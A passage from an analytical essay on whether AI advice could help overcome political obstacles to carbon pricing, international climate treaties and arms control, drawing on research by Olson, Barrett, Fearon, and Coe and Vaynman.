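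AI could also correct politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who learned otherwise would have a selfish reason to fund prevention and advertise it, and only the legislator, not the voters, would need to trust the AI. But legislators could learn the same thing from an ordinary opinion poll today.

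## Carbon pricing and the power of concentrated losers

A carbon price works by reducing sales of coal, oil and gas, so some companies, workers and regions stand to lose a great deal from it, whereas the cost of preparing for a pandemic is spread thinly across all taxpayers. Many economists recommend carbon pricing as the cheapest way to cut emissions, yet governments have repeatedly delayed, weakened or repealed it.

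In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a policy costs 1,000 people $100,000 each and gives 100 million people $5 each. The losers lose $100 million in total, and the winners gain $500 million. If either side could shift the policy's chance of passing by 10 percentage points with a $1 million campaign, that shift would be worth $10,000 to each loser but only 50 cents to each winner. The time a winner would spend reading a request for a donation is worth more than 50 cents.

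The losers also have a collective action problem, since each would prefer the other 999 to pay. But a trade association can keep track of 1,000 members and press the ones who haven't contributed, which nobody can do with 100 million. Organizing is easier still if the losses fall on a few companies. If five companies lost $20 million each, the campaign would be worth $2 million to each, and any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign.

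Besides money, the losers can draw power from party ties and from where they live. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger argues that fossil fuel interests often have allies in both main parties, because the companies are close to the right and their workers' unions are close to the left. The losers then have a say whichever party wins. They may also live in marginal seats, where a mine with 2,000 workers can decide the result even though it hardly matters to the national economy. The winners' $5 gains don't sway seats in this way, so a party that needs the seat will protect the mine.

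### The lobbying over Waxman-Markey

The Waxman-Markey bill would have limited greenhouse gas emissions across most of the US economy by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago.

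*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimated what this spending achieved. A company's public statements are an unreliable guide to whether it expects to lose from a bill, so Meng and Rode used share prices. While Congress was debating the bill, people could bet on whether a law of this kind would pass. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors evidently expected the bill to hurt it. Meng and Rode then compared each listed company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying records.

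DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) explains that companies spent more on lobbying when the bill was likely to have a larger effect on their share value. Companies that expected to gain lobbied too, which fits Olson's logic, since a large gain is as much reason to act as a large loss. But the losers' lobbying was more effective. One likely reason is that a bill has to survive every stage, so its opponents only have to defeat it once.

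Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model to calculate that all the lobbying together lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. The expected cost to society was $60 billion in 2018 dollars, about 85 times what the companies spent. That figure implies that the law would have been worth roughly $460 billion, since $60 billion is 13% of that.

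These figures depend on the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened without lobbying. Even if they are right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. Meng's emLab account, *Political lobbying and climate policy*, lists other common explanations for the failure. Ted Kennedy's death left the Democrats without the Senate majority they needed to overcome delaying tactics, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing. The Democrats withdrew the bill in 2010, a handful of votes short.

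### Repeals, ballots and delays

Australia began charging its largest emitters for carbon in 2012 and used much of the money to cut income tax and raise pensions. Tony Abbott, then opposition leader, promised to abolish the charge. He won the 2013 election, and his government repealed the charge in July 2014.

Washington State's voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016, although it came with a cut in sales tax and its opponents spent comparatively little. They rejected a carbon fee in 2018, after oil companies and their allies spent about $30 million fighting it. In 2021 the legislature passed a system of tradable permits without a referendum. Opponents forced a vote on repealing it in 2024, but about 62% of voters chose to keep it. By then the state was spending the proceeds on public transport and other projects, so people stood to lose something from repeal.

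Canada's experience is harder to explain with Olson's logic. From 2019, the federal government charged for the carbon in petrol and heating fuel in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and returned most of the money to households. The independent Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that most households got back more than they paid, though the results were less favourable when they included effects on wages and investment income. After years of Conservative campaigning against the charge, the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, cut it to zero from April 2025, just before an election, but kept the carbon price on heavy industry.

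Concentrated losers don't always win, since Canada kept its carbon price for industry but ended its consumer charge. The industrial price was easier to bear than it sounds, because companies paid only for emissions above a benchmark. But millions of drivers saw the cost of the consumer charge every time they filled up. A small loss spread over many voters can evidently be as dangerous to a policy as a large loss for a few companies, if the voters notice the loss and a party promises to end it.

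The European Union faces the same difficulty. Its first carbon market has covered power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and emissions in the sectors it covers have fallen by more than half, according to European Commission figures in Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026). A second market, ETS2, will make fuel suppliers buy permits for the fuels people burn in vehicles and buildings. It is meant to help cut emissions in these sectors to 42% below their 2005 level by 2030. By 2023 emissions from buildings had fallen by 32% but those from transport by only 5%, according to the Irish Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026).

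ETS2 was due to start in 2027, but governments delayed it to 2028, fearing that higher energy prices would hit poor households hardest. They then weakened it. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that the EU will be able to release 40 million extra permits instead of 20 million when the price rises above €45 a tonne in 2020 prices.

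This did not end the opposition. In November 2026, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic demanded that ETS2 be delayed to 2030 (Euronews, *Visegrad Group leaders demand ETS2 delay to 2030*, 2026). Their prime ministers cited inflation, energy prices and protests (Domácí Politika, *Čtyři premiéři chtějí od Bruselu odklad ETS2 až do roku 2030*, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Spain, rejected any further delay, arguing that Europe's dependence on imported fuel makes the market more urgent (Plevák, *Osmička zemí EU odmítá další odklad ETS2*, 2026). Both groups were responding to the same rise in energy prices, which had added €127 billion to the import bill since the Strait of Hormuz closed early in the year. ETS2 is still officially due to start in 2028, but the Commission is updating its assessment of the market's effects at the request of the October summit.

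The proposed charge on shipping has made less progress. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, approved draft rules called the Net-Zero Framework. The rules would limit emissions per unit of fuel energy and charge ships that exceeded the limit. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, and in October 2025 governments accepted a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

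Delegates met again in London in the first week of December 2026 and postponed the decision a second time. Most countries supported the core design, but a handful blocked progress, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended not holding a vote on the grounds that forcing a decision could complicate later work on applying and verifying the rules.

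The delegates did agree on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the framework's two levels of emissions targets with a single one, at least at first, and leaves the numbers undecided. It also adds an option based on a proposal from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A shipping company that missed its target could invest in projects to clean up shipping, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into a fund to help developing countries.

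### Whether correct information changes minds

Many people believe that a carbon price will cost them more than it would, so better information ought to win some of them over. France is a good place to test this. In 2018, the Yellow Vest protests against rising fuel taxes forced the government to abandon its planned increases in the carbon tax. Soon afterwards, Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, surveyed a representative sample of French people about a carbon tax whose proceeds would be split equally among all adults. People who burned a lot of fuel would pay more than they received, but most people would receive more than they paid.

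According to a summary by Douenne, about 70% of households would have gained from the policy, but only 10% of respondents supported it. Most people thought they would lose money. They also thought that the tax would hurt the poor most, which was wrong, and that it would do little for the environment. An earlier version of the study, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020), estimated that correcting these three beliefs would produce a majority in favour.

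The researchers tried to correct them by estimating from each respondent's circumstances whether the household would gain or lose, and telling the respondent the result. Few changed their minds, and people revised their beliefs more readily for the worse than for the better. Opponents of the tax tended to dismiss good news about it. Douenne and Fabre say this could reflect distrust, uncertainty or motivated reasoning, in which people who already dislike a tax look for reasons to think it will hurt them.

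Distrust may be reasonable here. An AI could calculate without error what a household would receive under the law as written, but it could not rule out that a later government would keep the tax and cut the payment.

Real rebates have not raised support for carbon taxes much more than hypothetical ones. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing*, studied Canada and Switzerland, then the only countries with such rebates. They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before, during and after the introduction of the 2019 charge, and ran a large survey in Switzerland. In both countries, many people did not know about the rebate, and those who did often greatly underestimated it. Telling people the true amount they received modestly raised support in Switzerland but may have lowered it in Canada, especially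 among Conservative voters. People's party loyalties shaped their view of the rebate more than their finances did.

The rebates in both countries were easy to miss. Canada initially paid them through annual tax returns, and Switzerland takes them off health insurance premiums. Canada switched to direct quarterly payments in 2022, but the charge ended less than three years later.

These experiments are a weak test of superhuman advice. A survey respondent can't argue with a short message, but an AI could go through a family's fuel bills, answer the family's questions and show them each month how much they had paid and received. French households' beliefs were far from the truth, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But the Canadian result suggests that a more accurate figure can backfire when people see the policy as belonging to the other party. Correct information also would not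 help with the 30% of French households that really would lose.

### Free riding or a fight at home

Political scientists disagree about whether climate policy is hard mainly because of free riding between countries or because of conflict within them. Free riding is the traditional explanation, since each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world benefits. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the main conflict is between winners and losers within each country. They find little sign that governments base their climate policies on what other governments do, as they would if free riding were the main concern. Instead, governments adopt and abandon these policies largely according to which side is stronger at home. Australia's repeal fits this account because it followed a change of government, not a change in what other countries were doing.

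*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) defines the two sides by what they own. Climate policy reduces the value of oil fields and coal plants, while climate change reduces the value of coastal homes and other vulnerable property. As both sides come to see their livelihoods or homes at risk, compromise becomes harder. The shipping talks are an example, with Saudi Arabia on one side and Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, on the other. After the latest delay, Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe accused oil interests of "destroying our home" and said Tuvalu might go to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News.

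In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg defend the free-riding account by arguing that it does not predict the pattern Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion on emissions cuts that would prevent $30 billion of damage worldwide, but only $3 billion of it at home. If the country cares only about itself, it does better by not spending the money, whether or not other countries make cuts. A government that ignores what others do may therefore still be free riding.

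This reply is right about the logic, and it weakens Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence against free riding. But it doesn't explain why a country's policy changes so sharply after an election, when its share of the global benefit stays the same. Domestic conflict explains that better, though free riding better explains why even governments that want to act usually do much less than would be best for the world.

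The two obstacles can also reinforce each other. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to the Commission in November opposing any further delay to ETS2. Germany already has a national carbon price on transport and heating fuels, which many other EU members lack. According to Der Spiegel, as reported by Clean Energy Wire, Merz was probably less concerned about the climate than about German companies, which would be at a lasting disadvantage if the other countries waited. So when some governments hold back, they create losers in the countries that have acted, and those losers have a reason to demand repeal.

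If free riding is the main obstacle, AI could help most by making agreements between countries easier to write and monitor. If the main obstacle is domestic opposition, AI would have to find policies that survive a change of government, because even a perfectly monitored treaty could collapse when a party opposed to it wins an election.

### Designs with fewer losers

AI advice could directly help design carbon prices. Governments often give companies some permits free, and emLab notes that Meng and Rode's results suggest that aiming these permits more precisely at the companies likely to fight a bill would raise its chance of passing. An AI that could estimate each company's losses accurately could identify where free permits would most improve the bill's chances. It could do the same for households, for example by finding rural drivers who can't yet avoid using a car.

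Suppose a better design moved $90 million of the gains to the losers in the example at the start of this section. Each loser would then lose $10,000 instead of $100,000, and each winner would gain $4.10 instead of $5. The five companies would lose $2 million each, so stopping the policy would be worth only $200,000 to any one of them. None would pay for a $1 million campaign alone, and even together they would only break even. The policy's net gain would still be $400 million.

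Some losses are harder to avoid through better design. A rural driver's higher fuel bill is a side effect of a carbon price, and a rebate can cover it without making the price less effective. But lower oil sales are what the price is meant to achieve. Any shipping rule that works will reduce demand for oil, so a redesign that spared oil producers completely would fail to cut emissions. The December outline illustrates this risk, because it accommodates the objectors partly by weakening the targets. AI might find a better compromise than the delegates did, but it would have to compensate producers for their lost sales, much as governments compensate coal regions.

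Accurate estimates would also reach the losers, and in Fernandez and Rodrik's model this can defeat a reform. Meng and Rode found that companies spent more on lobbying when they had more at stake, so a company that discovered it stood to lose a lot would probably start lobbying. Others would discover that they stood to gain, and might lobby in favour. But the losers' lobbying was more effective in the fight over Waxman-Markey, so better information for both sides could still make a bill less likely to pass. Better information would help more where companies had overestimated their losses, because some would find that the policy was not worth fighting.

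## Free riding between states

A national carbon price binds only one country, even if it survives every election. Governments sign treaties to bring in other countries, but no world police force can make them join, and members can withdraw. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Barrett (1994) reasoned that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the other members would respond to its departure. He found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource they want to protect.

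### A treaty among 150 countries

In a hypothetical world of 150 identical countries, cutting emissions costs a country 100 and gives every country, including the one that cuts, a benefit of 40. A country that cuts alone loses 60, so no country cuts alone. If all 150 cut, each pays 100 and receives 6,000, a gain of 5,900.

Suppose an AI explains this to every government and they all believe it. A government that expects the other 149 to cut would gain 5,900 by joining them and 5,960 by staying out. By staying out, it would save 100 and lose only the 40 that its own cut would have brought it. Each of the other states would also lose 40, but those losses would fall on other governments' voters. So each government can know the best joint outcome and still do better by staying out, and an AI that served it faithfully would advise it to do so.

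A small treaty can still be stable. If two countries cut, each would pay 100 and receive 80, so they wouldn't do it. If three cut, each would receive 120 and gain 20. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting, and the one that left would lose its gain of 20. A fourth country already receives 120 without cutting and would gain only 60 as a member, so it does better outside. With three countries cutting and 147 not, the world gains 17,700, which is 2% of the 885,000 it would gain if all 150 cut.

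The countries might try a rule that nobody cuts unless all 150 sign. But if one refused, the other 149 would each have to give up 5,860 to carry out their threat. They would rather go ahead without the holdout, and the holdout knows this. The rule would work if the countries could credibly commit to not going ahead, but better information would not enable them to do that.

In Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the number of countries that join a treaty is roughly the cost of a cut divided by the benefit it brings each country, rounded up. If a cut cost 149 and brought each country 1, all 150 countries would sign, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

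Real countries differ in size, and a large one keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated that if each country set the carbon price that was best for itself, the world average would be about 12% of the price that was best for all countries together, compared with zero in the example. Both calculations treat each country as a single actor with a single interest, so they leave out domestic conflict over carbon pricing.

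### When AI lowers the cost

Suppose AI designs cheaper ways to cut emissions. If the cost falls from 100 to 90, the treaty still has three members. If it falls to 50, two countries are enough to make cutting worthwhile, since each receives 80 from the two cuts. A third would gain 70 by joining and 80 by staying out, so the treaty shrinks to two members. The world then gains less than before, even though cutting costs half as much. If the cost falls below 40, every country cuts for its own benefit without a treaty.

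| Cost of a cut | Countries that cut | Gain to each country that cuts | Gain to each country that doesn't | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 20 | 120 | 17,700 |
| 90 | 3 | 30 | 120 | 17,730 |
| 50 | 2 | 30 | 80 | 11,900 |
| 39 | 150 | 5,961 | None left | 894,150 |

A moderate saving can therefore leave in place, or even widen, the gap between what countries do and what would be best for them all, but a large enough saving closes it. The perverse result at 50 depends on assuming that a country either makes the whole cut or does nothing. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, also consider countries that can cut by any amount. If each further tonne costs steadily more than the last, the stable group has three members however cheap the technology becomes. But all countries cut more as costs fall, so cheaper technology still helps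 the world. If each country can cut twice as much for the same cost per tonne, the gain from the treaty doubles, although with 150 countries it is still only about 0.05% of the potential gain.

Karp and Simon also show that cheaper technology can enlarge the group. When a new member joins, the existing members cut more deeply because they now take its interests into account. If deep cuts cost little more per tonne than moderate ones, this response can be large enough to make joining worthwhile. But by their formula, the cost per tonne of the deepest cuts would have to rise 64 times more slowly than before to hold ten countries together, and nearly 22,000 times more slowly to hold 150.

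### Known and unknown thresholds

In the example, every cut is worth the same. Some dangers may instead have a threshold, such as a level of carbon dioxide beyond which an ice sheet collapses. If countries know exactly where the threshold is, each has a strong reason to do its share, because a small shortfall means disaster for everyone. Barrett points out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the danger itself then in effect enforces the treaty.

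*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, though neither was binding.

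When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. All 10 groups avoided the disaster when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of 20 groups avoided it. These groups proposed higher targets than the others but bought only about half as many chips. Roughly four in five of their students bought fewer than they had pledged.

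The students were responding to their incentives. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 135, the last student can prevent a €15 loss by buying 15 chips for €6. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A €1 chip is then worth €0.20 to the buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05), so it isn't worth buying, although it is worth €2 to the group.

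A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated that cooperation should become possible once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. They compared five ranges, each with ten groups of ten students.

| Chips needed | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
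|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games. The important new results are for the intermediate ranges. Narrowing the range by 80%, from 100 chips to 20, made no group safe. Narrowing it by 90% made four groups safe and gave the other six at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe.

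These experiments are the best evidence that better science could turn a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs. They also suggest that an AI would need to discover the precise location of the threshold, which made a great deal of difference in the experiments, while a more exact estimate of the damage made no significant difference.

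Real countries would receive such a discovery after years of uncertainty. To reproduce this, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play for ten rounds and gave some groups a warning halfway through. Nine of 10 groups that knew from the start that they needed $120 raised it. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240 and no warning came, 3 of 10 groups raised $120. Four of 10 did so after a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, and 7 of 10 after one that narrowed it to $108–132. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions, but with so few groups, the rise from three successes to seven could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received it raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $22.

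Climate thresholds are much harder to pin down. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that puts the threshold for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks that scientists would have to reduce the uncertainty almost to zero and never will, because too much about abrupt climate change is unknowable. Superhuman AI might prove him wrong, but even a large improvement on today's estimates might not be enough. The improvement would also have to come while countries still have time to cut emissions.

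### When learning reduces cooperation

If there is no threshold, better science can even reduce what a treaty achieves. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) studies countries that are unsure how much harm emissions do. In the example with 150 countries, suppose a cut costs the country making it 100 and brings every country a benefit of either 24 or 56, with equal probability. The average benefit is still 40, so if countries act without learning which figure is right, three of them sign and cut.

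If an AI reveals the true benefit before countries sign, five countries cut when it is 24, but only two when it is 56. Average membership rises from 3 to 3.5, but the expected total gain falls from 17,700 to 17,050 because fewer countries cut when cuts are worth more. If the AI reveals the benefit after countries have signed but before they cut, the expected gain falls to 8,300, because two countries join and they cut only if the benefit is 56. Kolstad and Ulph found the same pattern in general, although if the harm is very likely to be low, a larger group can survive even when countries learn the benefit after signing.

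They also describe an older model by Na and Shin, in which three countries don't know at first which of them will gain most from a treaty. All three will sign before they find out, but not after. This resembles the reform in Fernandez and Rodrik's model that passed only while voters didn't know who would lose.

This is a weaker objection to AI advice than it may seem. The loss from learning before signing is under 4% in the example. It arises because fewer countries sign as the benefit of cutting grows, and Karp and Simon show that this doesn't always happen. Locating a threshold precisely, by contrast, gives each country a selfish reason to cut. Still, the models show that a correct forecast can leave a group of countries worse off, though it would not hurt a single decision-maker, who could always ignore it.

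### Penalties and repeated dealing

Countries negotiate with each other year after year, so they could punish a cheat later. Suppose one of the 150 countries skips its cut for a year and then resumes, and the treaty requires the other 149 to stop cutting for a year as punishment. Each of them would get 40 that year, from the cheat's cut, instead of 5,900. Barrett argues that they would rather forgive the cheat, so they would not carry out the threat. In a treaty among three countries, the other two would each get 40 by punishing and only 20 by forgiving, so they would punish. With four members, each would get 60 by forgiving, so they would forgive. Repeated negotiation therefore supports a group of three, just as a single decision does.

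Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, are more hopeful. In their model, patient countries can reach an effective agreement after a series of weak, short-lived ones, provided they believe that cooperation is possible but difficult. Because the outcome depends on what governments expect from reopening the talks, an adviser they all trusted might help them reach such an agreement.

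Trade penalties change the incentives more directly. In the example, a country saves 60 by staying out of a treaty that the others keep. A penalty of slightly more than 60 would make it join, and if every country joined, none would pay the penalty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries if the carbon price was no more than $50 a tonne.

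A climate club's effect depends heavily on who starts it. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimated that a club founded by the European Union and the United States could get every country to accept a carbon price of $53 a tonne, which would cut world emissions by 18.6%. If China were also a founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two-thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. If the EU were the only founder, the club would achieve about one-third of that ideal.

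Farrokhi and Lashkaripour needed new formulas to calculate the best penalties for so many countries, because doing it by brute force was practically impossible. An AI could calculate the penalties for any set of founders and update them as trade changed. But the founders would still have to want to form the club, and a powerful country can also threaten penalties to block a climate agreement, as the United States did over the shipping charge.

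*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club that accepts any method of cutting emissions. The paper acknowledges that this raises unsettled questions of world trade law, but predicts that a panel of judges would approve the club. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that countries might see strong trade restrictions as neither believable nor legitimate. He preferred to divide the problem into separate but linked agreements.

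### What AI monitoring could add

AI could make it much easier to see who is cutting emissions, but Barrett's model already assumes that everyone can see this. He also found that, in cases like the example, the treaty would gain no members even if every member always kept its promises. The 147 countries outside it stay out openly. Monitoring matters more in arms control, where states fear secret cheating.

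Better monitoring could even discourage countries from joining a treaty. Battaglini and Harstad, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, compare treaties that can specify how much each country invests in green technology with treaties that can't. When a treaty can specify investment, most countries prefer to free ride. When it can't, countries that have invested are in a weak bargaining position at each new round of talks. A long agreement avoids this problem, but only a large group will sign one, so countries have a reason to join and keep the group large. An AI that made green investment easy to verify might remove that reason by allowing treaties to specify it.

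Monitoring looks more useful for border taxes, which charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that even well-designed border taxes would deliver only 3.4% of the emissions cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price could achieve. One reason is that these taxes are based on a country's average emissions for each industry, so a foreign steelmaker that cleans up its own plant pays almost the same as before. If AI could measure each plant's emissions reliably, cleaner firms could pay less, which would give firms a reason to invest in cutting emissions. Border taxes would still not cover goods that never cross a border. They would also reduce demand for fossil fuels, making those fuels cheaper for countries without a carbon price.

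## Monitoring, secrecy and trust in arms control

Most arms races involve only a few states, so free riding is less of a problem than in climate policy. If two rivals each scrapped half their missiles, the balance between them would change little and both would save money. Yet states seldom make such agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of economic output.

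### Bluffs and broken promises

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks a similar question about war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each can expect only 30 from a war, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than that. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight.

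Each state has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting them. Its rivals therefore discount what it tells them. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

States may also hide their strength. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without ruining the plan. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

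AI might have helped Russia here by estimating Japan's strength from shipping, budgets and training without Japan's cooperation. A state's willingness to fight would be harder to estimate, because it depends on what its leaders privately think. Fearon shows that two states can agree on who would probably win and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other is prepared to suffer.

Fearon's other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose a rising state and a declining state share an income of 100 a year for two years. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only 30% next year. The winner would take all the remaining income, and a war would cost each side 20. By attacking now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20, or 120. If the rising state promised it 65 a year, both would do better than by fighting. But next year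 the declining state could expect only 10 from a war, so the rising state could cut the declining state's share to about 10. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 this year, the declining state would get only about 110 in total, so it attacks.

Neither state in this example is mistaken about anything, so better information would not prevent the war. An accurate forecast could even cause a war, by revealing a coming shift in power that the declining state had overlooked. Arms treaties have the same problem, because a state that accepts equal limits today may want to break them once it has a technological lead.

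### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare partly because inspections that reveal cheating could also expose a state's military weaknesses. They consider the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other. But while checking a base for banned missiles, they might also discover how best to attack it.

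In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly, and the other can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. A deal would spare both states the burden of arming or fighting, but monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would not gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. The results are similar when both sides can arm.

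For example, suppose a state would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if its rival caught it. The state would expect no gain from cheating once the chance of detection reached 60%. The rival would lose 40 by attacking without inside information. At a missile factory with few other secrets, each percentage point of detection might give the rival information worth 0.5 in a war. The rival would then expect to gain from attacking only if the chance of detection rose above 80%, so monitoring with a 60% to 80% chance of detection would support a deal.

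At a military base full of other secrets, each point might be worth 1 to an attacker. The inspected state could then safely allow at most a 40% chance of detection. Its rival would still need 60%, so no level of monitoring would satisfy both.

If monitoring revealed nothing useful to a rival, states could accept any amount of it, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. States can also do without inspectors if their spies and satellites can already detect enough of any cheating.

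### Battleships, missiles and palaces

Coe and Vaynman tested this reasoning on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so the treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft did need inspections, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly serve a war effort. France insisted on them, but Britain refused, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the head of the Royal Navy's ministry called "the bareness of the cupboard".

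The superpowers solved a similar problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At a Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Inspectors might miss some violations, but both sides judged that the inspections would catch enough.

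Better design only partly explains this success. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to the New Books Network, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power fits that argument.

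Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the obstruction took place at sites like these.

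Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. Their evidence about Saddam's motives is persuasive, but it doesn't show that full inspections would have prevented the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential palaces and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States still invaded four months later. Those inspections may have been too brief to reassure Washington, or Washington may have wanted a new government in Baghdad regardless of what the inspectors found.

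### Why biology is harder to inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Soviet Union joined the convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1995 its members began negotiating a verification protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

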